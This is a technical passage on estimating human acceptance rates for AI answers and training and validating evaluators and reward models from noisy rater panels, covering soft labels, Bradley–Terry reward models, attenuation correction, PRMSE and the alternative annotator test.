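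With 20 raters, the standard error of an acceptance percentage for a single answer is still about 9 percentage points, and halving it would take 80 raters, so 20 is not a special threshold. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured a different quantity, the amount of disagreement about each item. He drew smaller panels from ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI ratings and compared their disagreement with that of all 100 raters. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 raters, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. These correlations are slightly too high because each small panel was part of the 100. A company that wants to know which answers divide its users therefore learns little from three raters per answer.

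### Wide acceptance and high quality

An acceptance percentage measures how many people find an answer acceptable, while an average score also reflects how much they like it. An answer that 90% of people accept is therefore not necessarily better than one that 70% accept. Suppose one answer is correct but dull, and nearly everyone would give it 6 out of 10, just above what most people consider acceptable. Another goes into much more depth, and 70% of people would give it 9, while the other 30% would find it too technical and give it 3. More people accept the first answer, but the second has a higher average score (7.2), and 70% of people would prefer it to the first.

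The percentage would rank answers by quality if people agreed on how good each answer is and differed only in the minimum quality they would accept. Even then, equal increases in the percentage would not mean equal increases in quality. If those minimums follow a bell curve, an answer has to improve about as much to go from 90% to 99% as from 50% to 85%. Once everyone accepts two answers, both score 100%, even if one is better.

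Direct comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which answer is better. In simulations with raters who had different thresholds, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found that comparisons classified items more accurately than majority votes for the same number of rating tasks. The advantage shrank somewhat as the number of votes per item grew. The result is less relevant when people want different things from an answer, and winning a comparison doesn't show that an answer is good enough to use. The company should ask for comparisons or graded scores when choosing between two good answers, but acceptance is more relevant for judging whether an answer meets a minimum standard.

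### What a cutoff does to borderline answers

Suppose the company uses only answers that at least 80% of the panel accepts. How strict this rule is depends on the size of the panel. With three raters, the vote must be unanimous, because two out of three is only 67%, but a panel of five can have one rejection. The table gives the chance that an answer passes.

| True acceptance rate | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
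|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 34% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| 80% | 51% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 73% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

With five raters, an answer with a true rate of 70% passes about half the time, so two separate panels would disagree about it about half the time. An answer with a true rate of 80% fails 26% of the time. Larger panels distinguish 60% answers from 90% answers well, but even with 20 raters, whether an 80% answer passes still depends heavily on chance.

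Under the beta-binomial model, about 84 of the company's 200 answers have a true acceptance rate of at least 80%. Applying the cutoff to the raw percentages would pass about 119 answers, including 43 that fall short, and reject 8 that qualify. If the company shrinks the percentages first, answers with four acceptances drop to 77%, and only the 65 or so with unanimous votes pass. The first count is too high because the raw percentages are too spread out, and the second is too low because the shrunken ones are too close together. The company should use the fitted beta distribution to estimate how many answers meet the standard.

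A majority vote is also a cutoff, at 50%, and it has the same weakness. *STABLEVAL* (2026) analyzes evaluations in which some items have a majority of only one vote. A different sample of raters can reverse those labels, and if two systems have similar scores, the reversals can change which one ranks higher. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. It happens because a majority vote reduces all the votes to a single label. If one of the three raters in the majority of a 3–2 split votes differently, the acceptance percentage changes by 20 points, but the label reverses.

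If the company must be confident that at least 80% of people would accept a particular answer, five raters are too few. The lower limit of the Wilson interval rises above 80% only with at least 16 raters, all accepting the answer.

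## Training an evaluator on acceptance percentages

Five raters give only a rough acceptance percentage for any one answer, but an evaluator learns from all the answers. Its predictions can therefore be closer to the true acceptance rates than the percentages in its training data are, if the errors in those percentages are random and the evaluator does not memorize them.

### Three targets from the same votes

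Suppose four of the company's five raters accept an answer. The company can turn their votes into a training target in three ways. It can use the majority label, which is 1. It can use the acceptance percentage as a soft label of 0.8. Or it can treat each vote as a separate example, so that the answer appears in the training data four times with the label 1 and once with the label 0.

Let $f$ be the acceptance probability that the evaluator predicts and $t$ the target. The two usual penalties are cross-entropy and squared error:

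$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -t\log f - (1-t)\log(1-f), \qquad \ell_{\text{SE}} = (f-t)^2.$$

With either penalty, the percentage and the single votes lead to the same best prediction. Write $a$ for the share of the $K$ raters who accept. Cross-entropy is linear in $t$, so its average over the $K$ votes is exactly the penalty for predicting $f$ when the target is $a$. For squared error,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(f-y_j)^2 = (f-a)^2 + a(1-a),$$

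and the last term does not depend on $f$. The equivalence requires every answer to have the same number of votes. If one answer has 20 votes and the rest have five, training on single votes gives that answer four times the weight. The company can reproduce this with percentages by weighting each answer by its number of votes.

Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence more steeply than squared error does. If the true acceptance rate is 60%, predicting 99% instead of 80% multiplies the squared error by about 4 and the excess cross-entropy by about 11.

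With unlimited data, an evaluator trained on majority labels would instead learn how likely an answer is to win a vote of five people. For true acceptance rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, that probability is 68%, 84% and 94%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) objects to majority labels because they force a model to express this kind of false confidence on ambiguous items. Their order stays the same, so majority labels do less harm if the company only wants to rank the answers.

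Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared all three targets on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, with about 50 votes per photograph. They trained a classifier on 80% of the photographs and measured its cross-entropy against the human votes on the rest. The cross-entropy was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with percentages, and 0.505 with one vote per photograph drawn at random for each pass through the data. They also proved that a randomly drawn vote pushes the model in the same direction as the percentage on average, but with extra variance. For yes/no votes this variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who accept, so it is largest when raters are evenly split.

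With only five votes per photograph, random draws did somewhat better than percentages (0.560 against 0.586). Each figure is an average of five training runs, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some studies overstate the benefit of training on percentages because they compare a new panel's percentages with older labels. Part of the gain comes from correcting errors in the older labels, which the new panel's majority labels would also do. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects. On a set of ambiguous images, training on percentages gave accuracy 4.0 to 7.1 points higher than training on the new majority labels.

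### Why random errors average out

Suppose 40 of the company's answers explain its refund policy in much the same way, and each has a true acceptance rate of 70%. Each answer's percentage from five random raters has a standard error of 20 points. An evaluator that cannot tell these answers apart minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of the 40 percentages for every answer. If the errors are independent, this average has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{40}$, or about 3 points.

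In practice the 40 answers would vary in quality. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, the evaluator would miss those differences and its typical error would be about 9 points, still less than half the error in the percentages. The evaluator works similarly to shrinkage, except that it moves each estimate toward the average of similar answers instead of the average of all answers.

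More generally, let the observed percentage be $a = p + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the true acceptance rate and $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages zero for every kind of answer. On new answers, the expected squared error of an evaluator $f$ is

$$E\big[(f(x)-a)^2\big] = E\big[(f(x)-p)^2\big] + E\big[\varepsilon^2\big].$$

The last term is the same for every evaluator, so the evaluator that best predicts the noisy percentages of new answers also best predicts their true rates.

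But training minimizes the error on old answers, and an evaluator can do that by fitting the noise in their percentages. In linear regression with $N$ answers and $d$ adjustable coefficients, a share $d/N$ of the noise variance remains in the predictions for the training answers. If there are 200 answers and their percentages have a standard error of 18 points, the noise left in the predictions has a standard deviation of about 4 points with 10 coefficients and 13 points with 100. With 200 coefficients, the model reproduces every percentage exactly, including the errors.

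A language model has far more than 200 adjustable weights, so a developer has to limit how closely it fits the data. She can adjust only a small part of the model, or stop training when the error on a separate set of answers stops falling (early stopping). In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, memorization increased the error. Cross-entropy was 0.503 when they drew a new vote for each photograph on every pass, but 0.669 when they kept the same drawn votes for 50 passes, although the votes came from the same people. Memorization may also explain why random draws did better than percentages with five votes, since changing labels are harder to memorize.

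The errors must also be independent across answers, which rules out errors from a rater's stable preferences, such as the dislike of bulleted lists.

### How many ratings the evaluator needs

Kohli measured how the size of the panel affects the trained model. He used 3,113 ChaosNLI items, each with 100 ratings in three categories, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model with only 86 million parameters. He trained it on 2,179 items, used 467 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the other 467. He drew between 3 and 100 ratings per training item and used the share in each category as the target. He trained a comparison model on majority labels.

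He compared each model's predictions with all 100 ratings using two measures. The first was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and human distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. The second was the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the ratings. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when opinion is evenly split, so the correlation shows how well the model can tell which items divide people. The table gives both measures, along with the share of the total gain between majority labels and 100 ratings.

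| Ratings per training item | Divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Three ratings give most of the improvement in divergence because divergence depends mainly on the share of the most common category. Entropy also depends on the less common categories, which a panel of three often misses.

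The results offer some evidence that errors average out. Three ratings correlate at only 0.44 with all 100 as a measure of how divided people are, while the model trained on such ratings reached 0.569 on items it had never seen. Averaging doesn't explain all of that performance, since the model trained on majority labels already reached 0.482. The advantage also disappears with panels of ten, whose ratings correlate with all 100 at 0.74, while the model trained on them reached only 0.608. To find out whether a particular answer divides its users, the company would do better to ask ten people than to use an evaluator like this one.

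Label smoothing makes a model less confident without requiring extra ratings. It takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the categories. Kohli tried five strengths, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.643 for models trained on the full percentages in the same experiment. This is to be expected, because smoothing treats unanimous and contested items alike. The strongest smoothing did slightly better than percentages on the most contested third of the items, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but much worse on the clearest third, at 0.265 against 0.121.

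Smoothing did better on overall divergence. The best setting lowered it from 0.226 to 0.175, over half the improvement from percentages. So a good part of the 81% gain from three ratings may come from making the model less confident, not from information about particular items.

The same pattern appeared in a DICES collection of 990 items that people had rated safe or unsafe. Three ratings captured 90% of the gain in divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation, and 20 ratings captured 97% and 90%, respectively. Kohli treats this result as exploratory because the two datasets differ in many ways, and he did not repeat the smoothing comparison.

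In another test, Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 ratings per item and evaluated against the other 20. Training on percentages still did better than smoothing, with an entropy correlation of 0.577 against 0.417. He describes this as a test on held-out raters, but ChaosNLI publishes only the totals for each item and doesn't identify who gave which rating, so the same person could be among the 80 on one item and the 20 on another. The test shows that the result doesn't depend on reusing the same ratings, but not that the model would predict new people's judgments.

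The panel sizes in the table are also somewhat optimistic. Kohli reduced only the training ratings, and used all 100 ratings on the validation items to decide when to stop training. A company with five ratings per answer would have to make that decision with noisier data. The larger model he tested had 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. He also kept the number of items fixed, so the table does not show whether a company should spend its money on more ratings or more items.

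The benefit of training on acceptance percentages depends on what the evaluator is for. An evaluator trained on percentages predicted the majority label with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for one trained on majority labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger model improved more, from 74.7% to 78.4%.

Although shrunken percentages are closer to the true rates than raw ones, strong shrinkage would make an evaluator's predictions too moderate, because the evaluator already averages over similar answers. For example, if one kind of answer has a true acceptance rate of 90% and the company first shrinks each percentage toward 72%, as in its best linear estimate, the evaluator will learn to predict about 82%. Kohli's results suggest that only light adjustments help. Adding a third of a vote to each category lowered the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137 with ten ratings,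 while adding a whole vote raised it from 0.160 to 0.209 with three.

### Yes/no votes on arguments

IBM researchers trained an evaluator on yes/no votes several years before language-model judges became common. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). For each argument, ten crowdworkers said whether they would recommend it to a friend for use in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The researchers chose a yes/no question because people differ in how they use longer scales.

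They wanted a score between 0 and 1 for each argument and considered three ways to get one. The simplest was the share of raters who said yes. Another was a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{yes}} w_j}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is rater $j$'s average kappa with other raters. They also used MACE, a statistical model which assumes that each argument has one true label and estimates how reliable each rater is. It outputs the probability that the true label is "yes".

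To compare the methods, seven people chose the better argument in pairs that two methods ranked differently. Their choices matched the weighted average rather than the simple average in 59% of these pairs, and MACE rather than the simple average in 61%. These margins are modest, and Gretz and colleagues had excluded pairs on which fewer than 70% of the seven agreed.

Weighting also changes what the score means. Suppose four of the company's raters each have a weight of 0.20 and accept an answer, while the fifth has a weight of 0.05 and rejects it. Weighting raises the score from 80% to 94%, which is an improvement if the fifth rater is careless but a mistake if she represents a fifth of the company's users.

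MACE departs further from an acceptance percentage because it pushes most scores toward 0 or 1. Gretz and colleagues tended to prefer the weighted average for this reason, though they trained models on both. Kohli found the same problem with the Dawid–Skene model, which, like MACE, assumes each item has one true label. The model assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 92% of the 990 safety items. With ten ratings per item, its output was much further from the full distribution of ratings than the raw percentages were.

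The IBM team then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict the scores, using squared error as the loss. They trained it on 49 topics and tested it on 15 others. Its predictions correlated at 0.52 with the weighted averages, compared with 0.21 for argument length. The raters agreed very little, with an average kappa of 0.12, which limits how high this correlation can be. When the researchers split the ten votes into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ten-vote score then has a reliability of about 0.59, and a new panel of five would correlate with it at about $\sqrt{0.42 \times 0.59} = 0.50$. The model therefore predicted the scores about as well as five new raters would, without having seen any votes on the test topics. This comparison is rough because the 0.42 comes from the whole dataset, but it suggests that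 training on many arguments can make up for very noisy votes.

Argument quality researchers have since turned to prompted models. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well 12 open-weight models reproduced human rankings by choosing the better of two arguments. The models' choices changed in at most 7.75% of cases across three runs.

### Votes between two answers

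Reward models usually learn from votes on which of two answers is better. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If three quarters of people prefer $A$ to $B$, a Bradley-Terry model should give $A$ a reward that is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If people are evenly split, the rewards should be equal. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) showed in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that training such a model amounts to predicting individual votes with a cross-entropy loss. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. A reward model trained on all the votes should therefore assign similar rewards to two responses when people are divided between them.

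In practice, this doesn't seem to happen reliably. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of paired AI answers: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In a sample of these pairs, differences in length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, while errors in an answer contributed to 14% and 24%.

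The team then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated scores gave the two responses in a pair rewards that differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on the better response, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when raters agreed on a tie. The model therefore scored divided pairs more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

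Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't fix this. It made the Bradley–Terry model less confident on all kinds of pairs, much as label smoothing does. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the answer it favored fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair looks more divided than a randomly chosen other pair. The models trained on all votes scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

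The Bradley–Terry model's assumptions explain this failure. According to Sun and colleagues, the model assumes that each answer has one fixed value and that raters deviate from it at random, with the same distribution for every pair. Under this assumption, people disagree only when two answers are close in value. But if half of the company's users strongly prefer a short summary and the other half a thorough one, that pair should get a gap near zero, just like two summaries that everyone finds equally good. Even a perfectly trained Bradley–Terry model could not tell the two cases apart.

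The test is also imprecise, because a few votes decide which pairs count as divided. If 65% of people prefer one answer and nobody declares a tie, four raters will be unanimous 19% of the time. This blurs the difference between the groups, but it would not explain scores below 0.5.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Zhang and colleagues proposed two reward models that predict a distribution for each answer instead of a single value. The first predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution:

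$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

During training, $\rho$ rises with the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. Suppose two answers have the same mean and $\rho$ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of people will call the pair a tie. If both are 2, it predicts that 30% will strongly prefer $A$ and 30% will strongly prefer $B$. The second model predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It needs scores for individual answers, which only HelpSteer2 has.

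| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC for divided pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

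The new models detect some disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, but their AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 is too low to determine whether a particular pair is divisive. They are more useful for choosing items that people should check. The second model identified the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and 21 of them involved a disagreement over whether the AI should comply or refuse.

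Prompted judges have the same weakness as ordinary reward models. On MultiPref, a judge based on a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators were divided and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept the single reward but changed the loss. They had a large language model judge each training pair ten times, and computed a margin $m$ that is 1 if all ten judgments agree and 0 if they split evenly. The loss for a pair becomes

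$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Subtracting $m$ pushes the model toward a larger gap on pairs where the judgments agree.

To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompt had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with one correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. With so few pairs, an improvement this small could be due to chance. Repeated judgments from one language model may also vary much less than judgments from different people, or vary in different ways. Padmakumar and colleagues used repeated model judgments because collecting new human votes for existing datasets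 would have cost too much.

A company with a real panel can calculate the margin from its raters' votes, which gives 0.6 for a 4–1 vote and 0.2 for a 3–2 vote. But even with a margin of 0, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in favor of the chosen answer. If the company instead uses the share of raters who prefer $A$ as the target in the cross-entropy loss, the loss for a 3–2 pair is lowest when the model predicts 60%, and any wider gap increases it.

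## Testing an evaluator against an unreliable panel

Suppose the company has trained its evaluator and has five people mark 200 new answers to test it. The evaluator's scores correlate at 0.65 with the panel's acceptance percentages. Even an evaluator that gave the true acceptance rate of every answer would reach only 0.76, because percentages from five people contain random error.

### Correcting for the panel's errors

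As before, let the panel's percentage be $a = p + \varepsilon$, the true acceptance rate plus the panel's error. If the evaluator's scores $f$ are unrelated to that error, then $\text{Cov}(f,a) = \text{Cov}(f,p)$. Dividing by the standard deviations of $f$ and $a$ gives

$$\text{Corr}(f,a) = \frac{\text{Cov}(f,p)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_a} = \text{Corr}(f,p)\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_a} = \text{Corr}(f,p)\,\sqrt{R_K},$$

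where $R_K = \sigma_p^2/\sigma_a^2$ is the reliability of the average of $K$ raters. Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. The company's panel of five has a reliability of 0.57, whose square root is 0.76. An observed correlation of 0.65 therefore corresponds to a correlation of $0.65/0.76$, or about 0.86, with the true acceptance rates.

The same evaluator would get very different results from panels of other sizes.

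| Raters per answer | Highest possible correlation | This evaluator's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Attenuation matters less when the company compares several evaluators on the same answers and ratings. It multiplies all their correlations by the same factor, so the best evaluator still ranks first, apart from chance differences.

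The corrected correlation is less certain than the observed one. With 200 answers, a 95% interval for the observed correlation of 0.65 is 0.56 to 0.72, which becomes 0.74 to 0.96 after correction. The panel's reliability is also an estimate, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.66. Even if the observed 0.65 were exact, that interval would put the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95.

Evaluators can be noisy too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how far language-model judges contradict themselves when they rate the same thing again. If $R_f$ is the evaluator's reliability from one run to the next, the correlation between its average score over many runs and the true rate is

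$$\frac{\text{Corr}(f,a)}{\sqrt{R_f\,R_K}}.$$

With $R_f = 0.90$, the company's 0.86 would rise to 0.91. The company should quote the higher figure only if it averages many runs.

### When the evaluator shares the panel's errors

The correction assumes that the evaluator's scores are unrelated to the panel's errors. Without that assumption, the observed correlation is

$$\text{Corr}(f,a) = \text{Corr}(f,p)\sqrt{R_K} + \text{Corr}(f,\varepsilon)\sqrt{1-R_K}.$$

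Suppose the evaluator and the test panel both dislike bulleted lists more than the rater population does, so the evaluator's scores correlate at 0.2 with the panel's errors. An observed correlation of 0.65 with the panel then means a correlation of 0.69 with the true rates, but the usual correction would report 0.86. If the evaluator copied the panel's percentages exactly, its observed correlation would be 1 and its corrected correlation 1.32, though its actual correlation with the true rates would be 0.76. A corrected value above 1 is a warning that something is wrong, but the evaluator's and panel's errors may not be independent even when the value is below 1.

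Testing an evaluator on the raters who trained it is an obvious source of shared errors. New raters help only if their tastes differ from the old raters'. The error can also go the other way, because if the evaluator scores lists higher and the panel happens to dislike them, the correction makes the evaluator look worse than it is.

A bias that the whole rater population shares is part of the true acceptance rate, so an evaluator with the same bias gets full credit.

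### Estimating the best possible score

Correlation ignores whether an evaluator is too generous overall, which matters if the company has a passing score. Researchers in automated essay scoring have a measure that takes this into account. Loukina and colleagues (2020) showed that the quality of the human marks strongly affects the usual measures of a scoring system, so results from marks of different quality are not comparable. They recommended PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

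$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(f-p)^2]}{\sigma_p^2}.$$

A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that gives every item the average rate scores 0. Nobody observes $p$, but the analyst can estimate the mean squared error against it by subtracting the panel's error variance from the mean squared error against the panel's percentages. She needs two or more ratings on at least some items to estimate that variance.

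For the company, the panel's error variance is 0.03 and the variance of the true rates is 0.04. Suppose the evaluator's mean squared error against the percentages is 0.0404. Its error against the true rates is then 0.0104, which gives a PRMSE of 0.74. This is the square of the corrected correlation of 0.86, as expected for an evaluator whose scores have the right average and spread. If the evaluator instead scored every answer 10 points too high, its correlation would stay the same but its PRMSE would drop to 0.49. Part of a 10-point gap might come from the panel, since the average severity of five raters has a standard error of about 4.5 points. PRMSE also depends on the same assumption of independent errors.

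Accuracy against majority labels has a ceiling as well. Lourie and colleagues (2021) estimated one for *Scruples*, a collection of people's ethical judgments about 32,000 real-life anecdotes, many of which divide opinion. They fit a statistical model of how the true distribution of judgments varies across items, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that knows each item's true distribution but not which people happened to answer.

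The company can do this with the beta-binomial model it used to shrink its percentages. An evaluator that accepted exactly the answers with a true acceptance rate above 50% would match the majority of five raters about 86% of the time and a single rater 76% of the time. One that accepted every answer would match them 79% and 72% of the time. An accuracy of 85% against the five-person majority is therefore close to the best possible, while 80% is barely better than accepting everything. These estimates depend on the fitted model's accuracy, and five votes per answer are too few to determine the shape of the distribution very precisely.

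### As good as a person

Many developers compare their evaluator with a human rater instead of a ceiling, arguing that it can replace a person if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, for example, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) report that their best grader, a language model prompted with a single rubric, came as close to expert grades as a small pilot group of nonexperts did, and sometimes closer, for less than a thousandth of the cost. They call the human comparison preliminary and urge developers to check such graders against experts in the field before using them.

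How impressive it is to match a person depends on how reliable one person is. On the company's panel, a single rater correlates with the average of the other four at only

$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{(0.04+0.15)\,(0.04+0.15/4)}} = 0.33.$$

If an evaluator's correlation with the true acceptance rates is $r$, its correlation with the same four-person average is $0.72\,r$. It needs an $r$ of 0.46 to reach 0.33. Such an evaluator would account for about a fifth of the variance in the true rates, yet the company could truthfully say that the evaluator agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

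The company is replacing a panel, so it should compare the evaluator with a panel. A second group of five raters would correlate at 0.57 with the first, compared with 0.65 for the evaluator. If the errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the evaluator's corrected correlation of 0.86 makes it as good at ranking answers as the average of about 11 raters, a much stronger claim than parity with one person. Even then, the evaluator may be worse in practice than 11 people because it repeats its mistakes. If it underrates answers about medicine, it will do so every time, whereas a new panel would bring different errors.

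Some measures, such as mean squared difference, make the human standard even easier to beat. A rater can give an answer only 0% or 100%, so the mean squared difference between one rater's marks and the average of the other four is about 0.20. An evaluator that gives every answer 72% has a mean squared difference of about 0.08, which is lower than any rater's.

When many items divide people, machine labels can also appear to match the human majority as well as people match each other, but they can fall well short when most items have consistent human labels (Elangovan et al., 2025). Suppose two people match 95% of the time on clear answers, while the evaluator matches a person 85% of the time. On contested answers, which 60% of people accept, two people match 52% of the time, while the evaluator accepts them all and so matches a person 60% of the time. If 80% of the test answers are contested,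 overall agreement is 65% for the evaluator and 61% for people. If 20% are contested, it is 80% for the evaluator and 86% for people, with the evaluator's agreement on clear answers unchanged at 85%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with different levels of human agreement. Five raters allow only a rough separation, but it would still reveal the evaluator's weakness in this example.

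### A case from the classroom

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows that an evaluator can beat human agreement and still have much wrong with it. The study used 63 expert raters' scores for mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. The raters had passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards aligned, but they still agreed poorly, with rank correlations between two raters of 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 aspects of teaching.

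Hardy trained small language models on lesson transcripts and these ratings. By the usual measures, the models were better than the experts. On lessons kept out of training, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with those of a randomly chosen rater than another rater's did, on all 13 aspects. For the quality of the teacher's explanations, the correlation was 0.46 for the models and 0.27 for another rater.

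However, the ratings were meant to measure something lasting about each teacher. Hardy estimated that stable differences between teachers accounted for 0.15 of the variation in human ratings of explanations and 0.00 of the variation in the models' ratings. He suggests that the models had picked up on ways of speaking that go with high scores but have no particular connection to good explanations.

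He then correlated human ratings of one lesson with a model's ratings of a different lesson by the same teacher, and corrected the result for the unreliability of both. A model that reacts to an incidental feature of one lesson gains nothing from it in this test unless the feature recurs in the other. The trained models did as well as people on two of the four aspects he examined most closely and worse on a third, explanations. The result for the fourth was unclear. GPT models given only a prompt did worse than people on all four.

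Corrected correlations are hard to trust when the correction is this large. For ratings of how teachers handle students' errors, the reliabilities were 0.13 for people and 0.10 for the trained models, so the correction multiplies the observed correlation, and any error in it, by almost nine. Hardy obtained corrected correlations of 1.0 between human raters but warns that these need not mean perfect agreement, since non-random errors can also produce them.

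The most worrying result is that every trained model was biased against Black teachers on the aspect where both people and models agreed least, even though the models again beat the human raters there, by 0.33 to 0.19. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for this aspect had the top rating, and Hardy thinks the models overfitted to those few examples, which may be unrepresentative.

### The alternative annotator test

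*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes/no answer to whether a model can stand in for a rater. A fixed threshold such as "agreement of at least 0.6" doesn't answer that question. The test needs at least three raters and a random sample of about 50 to 100 items, though the usual version can work with as few as 30.

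1. Leave out one rater, $j$. For each item that $j$ marked, calculate how well the model's mark agrees with those of the remaining raters, and do the same for $j$'s mark. For categories, the score is the share of remaining raters who gave the same mark. For numbers, it is based on the typical distance from their marks.
2. Calculate $\rho^f_j$, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho^h_j$, the share on which rater $j$ did at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
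3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose the company runs the test on 100 answers and compares the evaluator with one of its five raters. The evaluator is closer to the other four raters on 12 answers, the rater is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f = 0.80$ and $\rho^h = 0.88$. With a tolerance of 0.2, the evaluator wins against this rater ($p = 0.018$), and it passes the test if the other comparisons look the same. With a tolerance of 0.1, it fails ($p = 0.36$).

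A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. This is deliberate, because the test weighs quality against cost. But the test gives models the most leeway when the raters are experts, and companies often pay for experts because mistakes are expensive. Such a company could choose a smaller tolerance, or require the model to beat more than half of the raters, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for high-stakes uses.

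On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one prompting technique. All six models are now old. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on aspects of color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Models usually needed fewer than 100 items to pass with a tolerance of 0.2 and 100 to 150 with a tolerance of 0.1, though on three datasets the best model failed at 0.1 with every sample size. A failure on 50 items may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

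To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho^f_j$ over the raters. This average usually ranked models much as accuracy or correlation did. On a set of news summaries scored from 1 to 5, however, the model with the weakest correlation with people (0.12) had the highest average (0.62), while the model with the strongest correlation (0.54) averaged 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven use of the scale. If most summaries get similar scores, a model can stay close to the raters' scores without telling good summaries from bad ones.

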